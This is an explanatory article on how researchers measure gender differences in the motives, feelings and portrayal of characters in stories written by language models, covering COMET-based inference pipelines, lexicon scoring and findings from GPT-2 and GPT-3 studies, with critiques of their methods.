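# Gender differences in the motives and emotional reactions of characters in stories written by language models

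## What researchers compare in male and female characters

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write a short story from a one-line request. The request usually leaves out most of the details, so the model fills in who the main character is, what that character wants and how everyone feels about it. Since at least 2021, researchers have collected large numbers of these stories and checked whether such details differ between male and female characters.

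> Mark's team lost the regional science prize. The judges' verdict made him furious. He stayed up all night rebuilding the machine, because he wanted to beat the winners next year. By morning his teammates were a little afraid of him.

> Maria's team lost the regional science prize. The judges' verdict hurt her. She stayed up all night rebuilding the machine because she did not want to let her teammates down. By morning they were grateful to her.

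The two stories have the same plot, in which Mark and Maria lose the same prize and do the same work overnight. Neither story contains any remark about men or women in general. The stories differ in the characters' portrayal, mental states and motives, which are worth considering separately.

*Portrayal* is the kind of person a character seems to be. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) examined it in terms of appearance, intellect and power. Mark comes across as formidable and Maria as considerate, though no sentence states either trait.

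*Mental states* are feelings, and it matters who has them and who caused them. Huang and colleagues distinguished the character's own feelings, the feelings other people cause in the character, and the feelings the character causes in other people. In Mark's story, the judges make him furious and his teammates feel afraid. A simple count of emotion words would not separate his fury from their fear. In *Once Upon a Bias*, a study of bedtime stories, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) counted words across all the characters in a story. Partly for that reason, they present their results mainly as differences in language, not as measurements of what the main character does.

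*Motives* are characters' reasons for acting. Mark spends the night in the workshop because he wants to win, and Maria does so because she doesn't want to disappoint anyone. A researcher who recorded only actions would score that night the same in both stories. Huang and colleagues sorted motives into categories such as family, money, power and risk.

One such pair does not prove bias, because plenty of men want to win and a writer is free to invent one. A claim of bias is about a pattern across hundreds or thousands of stories.

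### Stereotypes that no sentence states

*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) follows psychology in defining a stereotype as an overgeneralised belief about the members of a social group. Bias is explicit when a text states such a belief outright, and implicit when the text conveys it through what characters do, want and feel. Huang and colleagues contrast "women are weak", which states the judgement explicitly, with "women cry", which mentions only behaviour and leaves the reader to infer that women are emotionally weak.

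That example is a little too easy, because "women cry" is a statement about women in general, and fiction rarely contains such statements. It contains sentences like "Tina cried", which is true of Tina. Another of their examples is closer to how stories work. It replaces the claim that women can't park with a scene in which a man guides a woman into a parking space without being asked. Readers can't tell from that scene alone whether it is biased, because any bias would lie in how often women in the stories need guiding compared with men.

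A filter that searches for insulting generalisations would therefore flag none of these stories. To find implicit bias, a person or program must first infer what a story leaves unstated. Huang and colleagues used COMET, a language model trained to infer the likely intentions, reactions and attributes behind an event, while other researchers rely on word lists or human readers. This inference can itself introduce a stereotype. Huang and colleagues removed names and pronouns before using COMET, but concede that it might still add some gender bias.

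Mark's and Maria's motives also differ in agency and communion, two dimensions that psychologists often use to describe people. *Agency* covers goals, ability, assertiveness and control, while *communion* covers warmth, care and connection with others. Wanting to beat the winners is agentic, and not wanting to let teammates down is communal. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) summarises the finding from social psychology that people stereotypically link agentic traits to male roles and communal traits to female roles. The literature review in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports that earlier work found the same split in generated text, where men were more agentic and authoritative and the language about women was more communal or emotional.

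Agency and communion are separate scales, so a character can have plenty of both. Muthukumarana and colleagues found words of both kinds in more than 98 per cent of their bedtime stories, so they compare the proportions. Communion is not a defect, and Maria's communal reason for working through the night is arguably better than Mark's. The worry is about a body of stories in which women seldom have any other kind of reason.

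Some researchers use a related pair of terms, *warmth* and *competence*, from the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that classifies stereotypes of social groups by those two dimensions. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) count words about sociability and morality towards warmth, and words about agency and ability towards competence. The two pairs of terms overlap enough to compare results roughly, but not enough to treat the scores as interchangeable.

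### Expected feelings and measured feelings

The psychologist Stephanie Shields sums up the general stereotype as "She is emotional, he is not." In *Speaking from the Heart*, she recalls asking undergraduates to describe the most emotional person they knew; over 80 per cent named a woman first. Brescoll (2016) notes in *The Leadership Quarterly* that the gap people expect between women's and men's emotional expressiveness is often two to four times as large as the gaps they expect in personality traits.

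*Not Only Top-Down*, a psychology paper, lists sadness, happiness, fear, jealousy, surprise, embarrassment, shame and guilt as emotions that people generally believe are more frequent in women, and anger, contempt, disgust and pride as emotions they believe are more frequent in men. The stereotype therefore varies by emotion, and it associates women with happiness as well as with unpleasant emotions.

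The split between anger and sadness is connected to agency. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) links anger to a desire for justice and sadness to seeing oneself as helpless in a bad situation. On that reading, Mark's fury, unlike Maria's hurt, implies that he deserved better and might do something about it.

These findings concern what people *believe* about men's and women's feelings. Measurements of the feelings themselves show a much less tidy pattern. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* gathers studies in which women reported more guilt, shame, crying and fear than men. The differences ranged from barely noticeable (0.12 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary) to large (1.11). Men scored higher on anger, antagonism, brow furrowing and loneliness, but only by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations,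 and some studies of negative emotions found no difference at all. If stories regularly portray men as angry and women as sad, the measured difference in anger gives only weak support for the portrayal of men.

The result also depends on what the researcher measures. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, women watching joyful videos showed more positive facial expressions than men did, but the two groups' ratings of their own joy did not differ significantly. Weigard, Loviska and Beltz (2021), in *Little evidence for sex or ovarian hormone influences on affective variability*, followed 142 men and women for 75 days and found more evidence of similarity than of difference in how their emotions varied from day to day. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009), in *She's Emotional. He's Having a Bad Day*, cite earlier work in which men's and women's reports differed when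 knowledge of gender roles influenced their answers, but not when they reported their immediate responses to specific events. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect the influence of gender stereotypes on how people answer questionnaires.

Barrett and Bliss-Moreau's experiment suggests how people keep the belief despite such mixed evidence. They showed 48 students 32 male and female faces with moderately angry, sad, frightened or disgusted expressions. A sentence under each face gave a cause, for instance that the boss had yelled at the person. The students then saw the faces alone and had to judge quickly whether each person was "emotional" or "having a bad day". They chose "emotional" more often for women, although the sentences had given an external cause for every woman's expression. Both male and female students did this.

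This result makes it harder to compare characters in fiction. A story could make a man and a woman equally angry but attribute her anger to her temperament and his to his circumstances, and a count of emotion words would not reveal the difference. The result also means that human readers are not neutral judges of characters' feelings.

### How a study assigns a gender to a character

Researchers first sort the stories by whether the protagonist is male or female. They usually take the protagonist to be the character mentioned most often and infer the character's gender from the pronouns. Because "she" may refer to the heroine or to her mother, software first has to work out which words refer to which character, a task called coreference resolution. It does this well on short texts. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, labelled 200 stories about talking animals by hand and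 found that their labels' agreement with the software's averaged 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

First-person pronouns don't indicate a character's gender. Huang and colleagues, who chose pronouns over names as the more inclusive method, generated 9,796 stories with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but could assign a gender to only 5,697. Most of the rest were narrated by an "I" or a "we". For this reason, and because pronouns are hard to trace in long stories with several characters, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) asked for the main character's full name and inferred gender from that. Both methods identify only the gender that the text signals.

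A third method is to specify gender in the prompt. Researchers then don't have to guess it, but they may end up comparing stories by the listener's gender instead of the character's. Muthukumarana and colleagues, for example, asked for stories for a daughter or a son, and the hero of a story for a daughter may still be a boy.

Most of these studies recognise only two genders, partly for practical reasons. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a survey of emotional experiences that recorded respondents only as men or women, and the psychology they build on has the same division. Singular "they" is also harder for software to trace because it looks like the plural. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), an evaluation of how models handle pronouns, adds that neutral and newly coined pronouns are rare in training text, which makes models less accurate with them. It also found more misgendering with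 these pronouns. Models rarely produce them either, and Finkley and colleagues found "they" used for a single character in only two of 23,800 animal stories.

Comparing only male and female characters can exclude much of the evidence. In 57 per cent of those animal stories the protagonist was "it" or had no pronoun, so a researcher who kept only "he" and "she" would have discarded more than half of them. The comparison also leaves out nonbinary characters and anything distinctive about how models write them. Ostrow and Lopez asked three models for such characters and found that all three often produced words about struggle. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and whispers followed them. The samples were small and the models date from 2024 or earlier, but a comparison of only men and women could not have found this pattern.

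### Sources of the differences and ways to test them

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of human writing. If the writers more often followed "she" with worry about the family and "he" with plans to win, the model learns that pattern the same way it learns grammar, and repeats it when it writes. Masoudian and colleagues add that models may also amplify such biases.

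This account is plausible, but the story experiments do not test it directly, and it leaves out the later training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. Finkley and colleagues suspect that this later training matters, because models from the same company can differ widely. GPT-4o made the animal hero masculine in 40 per cent of stories, while its successor GPT-5.1 did so in 65 per cent. They acknowledge that differences in the original training text or the models' design could also explain the gap.

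Researchers study these patterns largely because of *representational harm*, which is harm done by the way a group is portrayed, as when repeated stereotypes reinforce hurtful behaviour towards its members. Being denied a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job, is a different kind of harm. A measured difference between characters does not by itself establish either kind, and Muthukumarana and colleagues say outright that the difference they measured does not show psychological harm to children.

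The basic comparison is between female and male characters written by the same model. It can show that motives or feelings vary with gender and, if the prompts are otherwise identical, that changing the gender caused the variation. It cannot show whether a human author would have done better.

Comparing a model's stories with human ones requires human writing produced under similar conditions. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-2's stories with ones people had written to the same titles, and Finkley and colleagues had answers from about 1,300 people to nearly the same story opening. A model that matched those answers exactly would still be unbalanced, because people made the story's animal masculine about three times as often as feminine.

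The remaining comparison is with the emotions people report having felt. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues took about 7,600 events from an international survey, asked models which emotion a man or a woman would feel in each, and compared the answers with the emotion the respondent had reported. Of the three comparisons, only this one can separate a stereotype about feelings from a reported difference in feelings. But because survey respondents were asked for occasions when they had felt a named emotion, such as anger or shame, the data can show which emotion went with a particular event but not how often men or women are angry.

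## How unstated motives and feelings are inferred from a story

The sentence "Tina made spaghetti for her boyfriend" doesn't include her reason for cooking or his reaction. Most readers infer both without noticing. A researcher with thousands of stories needs software to do the same, trained on people's guesses about everyday events.

### Event2Mind and the film scripts

*Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018) collected people's guesses about the unstated motives and feelings behind 24,716 short event phrases. The phrases came from everyday stories, blogs, books and a list of idioms, with each person replaced by a label such as PersonX or PersonY. For each phrase, three paid online workers were asked whether PersonX acted on purpose, and if so why, and how PersonX and anyone else would feel afterwards. For "PersonX starts to yell at PersonY", the workers suggested that PersonX wanted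 to express anger and would feel mad or frustrated, while others would feel shocked or humiliated.

The workers often disagreed, though on the multiple-choice questions they disagreed only about half as often as they would have if they had answered at random. Rashkin and colleagues accept this disagreement because many events have more than one sensible reading. For example, someone who has just taken a test may feel relieved, stressed or both.

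They trained a neural network on the answers so that it could produce motives and reactions for new phrases, then applied it to the scene descriptions in 772 film scripts. For example, when Vivian in *Pretty Woman* sits on her bed lost in thought, the network predicts that she is sad or worried. They sorted the output with LIWC, a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as family or money, and tested which categories were associated with a character's gender. Because women appeared in only 29 per cent of scenes, they controlled for the amount of text about each character.

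Women's actions more often had motives to do with friends, family, food, the body and sex, and men's with achievement, power, work, risk, anger and death. Other characters tended to have positive feelings after women's actions and sad or angry ones after men's. The men's own reactions mostly had to do with work, achievement and power.

The network received only "PersonX" in place of the character, so it produced the same output for a given phrase whether a man or a woman was acting. The gender difference therefore came from the actions the screenwriters gave their characters, and it depended on the crowdworkers' opinions about what those actions mean. The network's mistakes probably matter less, since the pattern was similar when Rashkin and colleagues used the crowdworkers' answers directly.

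### COMET and its dimensions

COMET works on the same principle with far more data. For *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers write more than 877,000 inferences about some 24,000 everyday events. Each inference belongs to one of nine *dimensions*. Dimensions whose names start with "x" concern PersonX, who performs the action, and those whose names start with "o" concern other people.

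In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) further trained GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, on these inferences. Each training example consists of an event ("PersonX goes to the mall"), a dimension (xIntent) and an answer ("to buy clothes"). Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the answer, given the event, the dimension and the answer's earlier words. The trained model can then write an answer on any dimension for an event that is not in the collection.

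The story studies use six of the nine dimensions. The examples below are crowdworkers' answers for "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", except the xReact example, which is for paying someone a compliment. Each percentage is the share of answers that human raters accepted as plausible.

| Dimension | Question | Example | COMET, one answer | COMET, ten answers | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
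| xIntent | Why did PersonX do it? | to be helpful | 90% | 68% | 91% |
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | add cream and sugar | 89% | 75% | 91% |
| xNeed | What did PersonX have to do first? | put coffee in the filter | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | good | 92% | 76% | 95% |
| oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | grateful | 70% | 38% | 86% |
| xAttr | What is PersonX like? | helpful, deferential | 77% | 57% | 78% |

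With one answer per question, COMET comes close to the crowdworkers on every dimension except oReact, the feelings of other people. The figure for ten answers is very low partly because many events affect nobody else. The right answer is then "none", which a list of ten different answers can contain only once. A study that takes several answers per sentence would still have this problem, because COMET would attribute feelings to people who had no reason to have them.

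Crowdworkers also scored low on xAttr. Raters rejected about a fifth of the traits the crowdworkers wrote, presumably because a single action is weak evidence of character.

### From a title to a set of inferences

Huang and colleagues built the pipeline that applies COMET to whole stories. They *fine-tuned* GPT-2, or trained it further, on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 five-sentence stories about daily life written by crowdworkers. They then gave the model titles from stories they had left out of training, and it wrote a new story for each title. It picked each word from the 40 most likely candidates, which keeps the text sensible while letting the stories vary.

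The worked example is a story about Tina. She works hard to make spaghetti for her boyfriend and is proud of it. He eats the whole plate and tells her it's good. Then she tries it, finds it disgusting, and is touched that he pretended to like it.

Coreference software finds five mentions of Tina ("Tina", "she", "herself" and so on) and three of her boyfriend, so Tina is the protagonist. The pronoun "she" identifies her as female.

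The software also records the subject and object of each sentence, because COMET's "x" dimensions describe whoever performs the action. Tina is the subject of the first sentence, and her boyfriend is the subject of the third.

Next, placeholders replace the characters. The first sentence becomes "Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA", which removes Tina's name and also the fact that CharacterA is her boyfriend. COMET then processes the sentences one at a time, and the researchers sort its answers onto five axes:

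- the protagonist's attributes, from xAttr: Tina is "friendly"
- the protagonist's motives, from xIntent, xWant and xNeed: she wants "to feed" someone
- the protagonist's own mental state, from xReact: she is "hungry"
- the feelings that the protagonist causes in others, from oReact: her boyfriend is "grateful" and "full"
- the feelings that others cause in the protagonist, presumably from oReact when someone else is the subject: Tina is "happy"

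Telling the last three axes apart depends on grammar, which can mislead. Tina is the subject of the final sentence, although her boyfriend's kindness moved her. A rule based only on subjects would probably record her being touched as her own mood and not as a feeling he caused.

### Turning inferred words into scores

The researchers need to turn words such as "friendly" into numbers that they can compare across thousands of stories. They do this differently for attributes, feelings and motives.

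They use *word vectors*, lists of numbers that represent words, for attributes. Software learns the numbers from a large amount of text, so words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the *cosine* of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

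Huang and colleagues compare each inferred word with a *lexicon*, a list of words on one theme. Their lexicon for appearance contains words related to "beautiful" and "sexual", and their lexicon for intellect contains words related to "intellectual". The association score S between an inferred word x and a lexicon L is the average cosine:

> S(x, L) = (1 / |L|) × Σ cos(e(x), e(a)), summed over every word a in L

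Here e(x) is the vector for x and |L| is the number of words in the lexicon. Real vectors in the study have 300 numbers. With *invented* vectors of only two numbers, suppose that "friendly" is (0.6, 0.8) and that the intellect lexicon contains just "clever" (0.8, 0.6) and "learned" (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products:

> friendly and clever: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
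>
> friendly and learned: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0
>
> S(friendly, intellect) = (0.96 + 0) / 2 = 0.48

Power has two opposite ends, so the researchers use two lexicons, one of strength words and one of weakness words. They average the vectors in each and subtract:

> power axis = mean vector of the strength words − mean vector of the weakness words

A word's power score is its cosine similarity with this axis. In another invented example, if the only strength word is "powerful" at (1, 0) and the only weakness word is "weak" at (0, 1), the axis is (1, −1). "Friendly" then scores about −0.14, slightly towards the weak end.

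Raw scores for different themes are hard to compare, so the researchers convert them to *z-scores* by subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean intellect score were 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.16, Tina's 0.48 would become 0.5, or half a standard deviation above average. The researchers then take the median z-score for female protagonists and for male ones. These medians show only how the groups compare with each other. A z-score of zero means that a character is average for this pool of stories, not that the character lacks intellect.

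The average-cosine score also doesn't distinguish flattering descriptions of a character's looks or mind from unflattering ones. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024), which reused this pipeline on longer stories, points out that the appearance and intellect lists have no opposite end, so "ugly" counts towards appearance just as "beautiful" does. A high score therefore indicates only that the character's looks or mind are a theme.

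They also compared the two scoring methods by hiding part of a lexicon of human ratings for pleasantness, excitement and dominance, then using each method to predict the hidden part. The rank correlation with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.34 to 0.53 for average cosine and 0.71 to 0.79 for the axis method. The axis method is clearly better, but it requires a list of opposites, so the scores for appearance and intellect still rely on average cosine and are somewhat less trustworthy than those for power.

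Huang and colleagues look up each inferred feeling in the NRC lexicon, so they don't need vectors for feelings. Saif Mohammad of Canada's National Research Council built the lexicon from human judgements of about 20,000 English words. It scores each word for *valence* (how pleasant the feeling is) and *arousal* (how excited or calm it is). "Amusing" is high in valence and "grief" is low, while "enraged" is high in arousal and "tranquil" is low.

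People are inconsistent when they rate words out of ten, so the raters instead saw four words at a time and picked the one with the most of a quality and the one with the least. Mohammad (2017) explains in *Word Affect Intensities* that these two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons between the words. Combining many such choices gives each word a fine-grained score.

The scores are reliable as averages, but *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) notes that men and women differ in how they perceive valence and arousal. It also cites a finding that these two measures do not clearly separate words for anger, fear and disgust, since all of them are unpleasant and many are intense. Valence and arousal can therefore show that one group of characters is more agitated, but they can't reliably show whether those characters are angry or afraid, which is the distinction behind the stereotype of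 the angry man and the fearful woman. A fixed lexicon also ignores context, so "touched" has the same score in a love story and in a story about an assault.

For motives, Huang and colleagues score the inferred phrases with LIWC, as Rashkin and colleagues did for films. They then use a regression to estimate how strongly the protagonist's gender is associated with each category, holding the total number of words constant. Without that control, male protagonists might score higher because they appear in more stories and so have more text written about them.

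Word counting is crude here too. In *Commonsense or Stereotype*, Huo, Yu and colleagues list "own", "order" and "allow" among the most frequent words in the power category of the 2022 version of LIWC, so a character who wants to order a pizza could add to that category's score. Testing dozens of categories will also produce a few correlations by chance. Rashkin and colleagues corrected for this. Huang and colleagues don't mention a correction, but most of the correlations they report have p < 0.001 and would probably remain significant after one.

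### One sentence at a time

COMET predicts that Tina's boyfriend is "grateful," which fits the first sentence of her story. The prediction looks less certain by the end, when he has forced down a plate of disgusting spaghetti and lied about it. COMET cannot revise the prediction because it processes each sentence separately.

*Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a story about a woman called Ella. In the first sentence, the water bill at her house has been high, and in the second, she walks around the property. From the second sentence alone, a reader could reasonably guess that she wants exercise or to admire the view, but anyone who has read the first will guess that she's looking for a leak.

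PARA-COMET is a version of COMET that receives the whole story along with the sentence in question. Human raters read the full story and judged both models' inferences. They found 49 per cent of COMET's inferences at least plausible when it gave its single most likely answer, and 64 per cent when it searched more widely. The best version of PARA-COMET reached 77 per cent. COMET's single answers had scored about 78 per cent on isolated events. The two experiments used different raters and rating scales, but the drop to 49 per cent suggests that context matters a great deal even in five-sentence stories. The stories came from ROCStories, the collection Huang and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-2.

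Some mistakes are strange, as when a blog post described lightning destroying a radio station's router and the narrator said that new equipment arrived right away. COMET suggested the motive "to be a good cook". Context reduces such mistakes but does not eliminate them. An automatic check found inferences that contradicted the story in 46 per cent of stories with COMET and 41 per cent with the best version of PARA-COMET.

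The comparison between men and women can still be useful despite these errors. If COMET misreads both groups' stories equally often and in the same way, the errors mostly make any real difference harder to detect. They create a false difference only if they depend on something that varies with gender. For example, women in the stories might more often do something ordinary for a reason given two sentences earlier, as Ella does. COMET would then assign trivial motives to women more often than to men, and this would appear in the regression as a gender difference. Nobody has tested the gender comparison for this kind of error in the work described here.

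### What anonymising the text fixes

Removing names and pronouns prevents COMET from inferring different motives based on those words. If Mark and Maria both "stayed up all night rebuilding the machine", COMET receives the same sentence and gives the same answer, so it can't label him ambitious and her anxious. Any difference in the inferred motives must therefore come from other differences in the stories' wording.

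That protection matters because COMET's output can change with the person it is about. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave COMET the names of 329 social groups. Its output included claims that Muslims cause terrorism and that Mexicans cause poverty. They had trained this version on ConceptNet rather than ATOMIC, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the story studies. Their prompts also named a group outright, which anonymised stories avoid.

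Huo and colleagues ran a closer test for a course project at the University of British Columbia. They tested two newer versions of COMET, both trained on an expanded ATOMIC, on 400 events, varying only the subject's name. In one version, the average score for positive sentiment was 0.123 with female names and 0.127 with male names. In the other, it was 0.131 with female names and 0.152 with male names. Anger words were more common with male names in the first version and with female names in the second. The names influenced COMET's output, but the effects were small and inconsistent in direction.

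The label "PersonX" was not quite neutral either, since in both versions the answers for PersonX resembled those for male names more than those for female names. A placeholder with the same bias in every story cannot by itself create a difference between male and female protagonists. The resemblance might mean, however, that COMET represents what "a person" wants as closer to what a man wants than to what a woman wants.

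Anonymising does not remove stereotypes about activities. In ATOMIC, the crowdworkers described someone who makes another person's coffee as "helpful" and "deferential", although the event description includes no mention of gender. If women in the stories make more coffee than men, COMET will tend to portray them as more deferential, and the researcher will find a gender difference in attributes. That difference comes partly from what women do in the stories and partly from the crowdworkers' opinion of people who make coffee. Gabriel and colleagues warn that the workers' "common sense" may belong to one culture and that the workers are not a representative group, citing a survey that found them heavily skewed demographically.

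Huang and colleagues suggest retraining COMET on less biased data. Mehrabi and colleagues tried a version of this by deleting every ConceptNet statement that their software classed as positive or negative about a group. Human raters judged 60.5 per cent of the retrained model's statements to be neutral, up from 55.8 per cent, but the share they considered valid fell from 55.8 to 49.9 per cent. Cleaning the collection may not be enough. In *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) trained versions of COMET using several combinations of language model and collection. Larger language models led to more bias in certain categories, which they attribute to what those models had learned before being trained on the collection.

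Other words can still reveal gender after names and pronouns are removed. To check for this, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from the words of a single anonymised sentence. It was right 57 per cent of the time, and they conclude that little information about gender remains. This figure is hard to interpret because 3,619 stories had a male protagonist and 2,078 had a female one, so always guessing "male" would be right about 64 per cent of the time. If they balanced the two groups first, 57 per cent is a little better than chance, but they don't mention doing so. A classifier that takes account of word order might also find more information.

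The placeholders have drawbacks as well. Once "her boyfriend" has become CharacterA, COMET's inferences can't distinguish a romantic dinner from a meal for a lodger. Because those inferences are the same whether a man or a woman performs the action, anonymising also hides any reader bias of the kind Barrett and Bliss-Moreau found with faces.

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz also scored the verbs and adjectives that the stories use to describe the protagonist, without using COMET. The differences between male and female characters were mostly in the same direction as with COMET's inferences, so it is unlikely that COMET created the differences. However, both sets of scores rely on the same lexicons and share their faults. The researchers also did not test whether a score for a whole story matches a person's impression of its protagonist.

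Another check is to run human-written stories through the same pipeline, as both teams did. If COMET associates making coffee with deference, it does so whether a person or a model wrote the story. This association could help explain a gap between male and female characters, but it is less likely to explain why the gap is wider in the model's stories than in the human ones.

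## What the inferences show in stories by GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and people

Huang and colleagues ran their pipeline on stories written by GPT-2 and on stories people had written to the same titles. As far as they knew, nobody had previously looked for gender bias in what generated stories imply. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards, so the results describe how one early model wrote. Still, most of what is known about the inferred motives of characters in generated stories comes from this study.

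GPT-2's stories had 2,078 female protagonists and 3,619 male ones, while the human stories had 3,127 female and 4,231 male. Excluding stories whose protagonist had no clear gender, the protagonist was male in 63.5 per cent of GPT-2's stories and 57.5 per cent of the human ones.

### Portrayal, feelings and motives in GPT-2's stories

COMET's inferences about male protagonists scored higher for intellect, and those about female protagonists scored higher for appearance. The human stories showed both differences too, but with a smaller gap in appearance. Huang and colleagues also measured power but drew no conclusion about it.

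Male and female protagonists' own feelings had about the same valence and arousal, which does not fit the simplest version of the stereotype, that women are more emotional. However, the researchers compared medians, which can hide differences between the groups. If COMET's typical reaction is something like "happy" for both groups, the medians will match even if one group has many more moments of terror.

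Female protagonists were more likely to make other people feel good, while male protagonists were more aroused by what other people did. That arousal could have been pleasant, such as excitement, or unpleasant, such as anger.

The first of these findings concerns the feelings of the people around the women. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues describe it as women being "more positive" when they interact with others, which would be a claim about the women's own feelings. The two can differ, since a heroine who cheers everyone up may be miserable herself.

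Both findings probably depend on oReact. Human raters rejected more answers on this dimension than on any of the other five COMET dimensions that the story studies use. But Rashkin and colleagues had found something similar in film scripts, where other characters tended to have positive feelings after women's actions. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though both systems learned from crowdworkers' guesses about everyday events and could share the same mistakes.

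The inferred motives differed in more ways. Women's motives more often concerned the body, sex and family, and men's more often concerned leisure, money, power, risk and death. Women's motives also scored higher on LIWC's discrepancy category, which covers words such as "should" and "would" that mark a gap between how things are and how they might be. Huang and colleagues interpret the death category as violence, but it could also include a man's wish to visit his father's grave.

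Some of these differences appeared only in GPT-2's stories. Huang and colleagues give the examples of risk, death and anxiety, which correlated with the protagonist's gender in GPT-2's stories but not in people's. The crowdworkers wrote about men who wanted money and power, but only GPT-2 measurably tended to write about men who wanted danger.

The human stories had no such correlation, and a lack of data doesn't explain why, since more of them had a gendered protagonist and they were longer (about 44 words and punctuation marks, compared with 37). But a correlation that is significant in one set and not in the other may still be nearly the same size in both. To show that GPT-2 differed from people, the researchers would have had to test the difference between the two correlations, and they don't report doing so. They also show the correlations as circles of different sizes, without numbers,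 so it is hard to tell whether men were slightly or much more likely to want risk.

### Guessing gender from the inferences

To measure how strong the overall pattern was, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to guess whether a protagonist was male or female from COMET's inferences alone. They used BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. It received the protagonist's inferred attributes, motives and feelings, including feelings caused by others, but not the feelings the protagonist caused in others. The classifier was correct for 68.15 per cent of the stories in the test set.

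Huang and colleagues conclude that the bias in GPT-2's stories is large enough to reveal the protagonist's gender. However, the paper does not give the balance of men and women in the test set, so it is unclear how much better the inferences are than guessing. Always guessing "male" would be right for 63.5 per cent of the stories. If the test set had the same mix, the improvement was fewer than five percentage points. It was about 18 points if the set had equal numbers of men and women, because guessing would then score only 50 per cent.

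The researchers may have balanced the groups, in which case 68.15 per cent is a respectable score. Their other classifier was right 57 per cent of the time from single anonymised sentences. That would be strangely low on an unbalanced set, because a classifier that finds nothing useful in its input normally learns to give the more common answer every time. This is a guess, and they may have prepared the data for the two classifiers differently.

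Comparing the two scores can't show whether COMET uncovered gender information that the words had concealed, because the first classifier had one sentence and ignored word order, while BERT is a far more capable model and had inferences from a whole story. A better test would have given BERT the anonymised stories themselves. Huang and colleagues also did not train a classifier on inferences from the human stories, so the score can't show whether GPT-2's characters were easier to tell apart by gender than those in the human stories.

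Even if a classifier could accurately predict characters' gender from their motives, GPT-2 might not be giving men and women different reasons for doing the same thing. Suppose GPT-2 wrote mostly about men whenever the title mentioned football. The classifier could then do well by treating "to score a touchdown" as a male motive.

### When the model chooses the plot as well as the gender

The football problem also applies to the motives. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 only a title, so it generated the protagonist's gender along with the plot. The stories about men and those about women were mostly generated from different titles.

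An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model writes 50 stories about camping and 50 about weddings. In 40 per cent of the camping stories the protagonist wants to take a risk, whether that protagonist is a man or a woman. In the wedding stories the figure is 10 per cent, again for both. The only difference is in who gets which plot:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Camping stories | 40 | 10 |
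| Wedding stories | 10 | 40 |
| Protagonists who want to take a risk | 17 of 50 (34%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

Male characters appear to be twice as keen on risk as female characters, although there is no difference within each plot. A model that writes about camping trips only with male characters may still be reproducing a stereotype, but the stereotype is about what men and women do, and changing how the model writes about motives would not remove it.

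One way to separate the two is to compare stories that begin identically. Lucy and Bamman (2021) did this with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They took sentences from 402 contemporary works of fiction that each named a main character without using "he" or "she", and had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times. GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a man in one continuation and a woman in another.

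One prompt, a sentence from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, describes a character called Douloti who understands some things and not others. In one continuation, Douloti is a man who doesn't care to understand and is content to know the facts. In another, Douloti is a woman who notices that someone else feels sympathy.

Lucy and Bamman used software to sort the vocabulary of all the texts into 50 topics, then estimated how much of each story belonged to each topic. They did this for all of GPT-3's stories, then for 7,334 stories paired by opening sentence, with each pair having one story about a female main character and one about a male. The figures below are differences in percentage points, and a positive number means the topic took up more of the stories about women.

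| Topic | All stories | Paired stories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life and feelings | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Family | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Appearance | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Politics | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines | −0.8 | −0.4 |

With 50 topics, the average topic takes up 2 per cent of a story, so a difference of 1.4 points is substantial. Pairing the stories halves the gap for family and machines, reduces it by more than half for politics, and hardly changes it for appearance. Some of the apparent gender difference in unpaired stories therefore seems to come from their opening sentences, but much of it remains when the openings are the same. The paired set also leaves out characters with clearly male or female names, which may account for some of the reduction.

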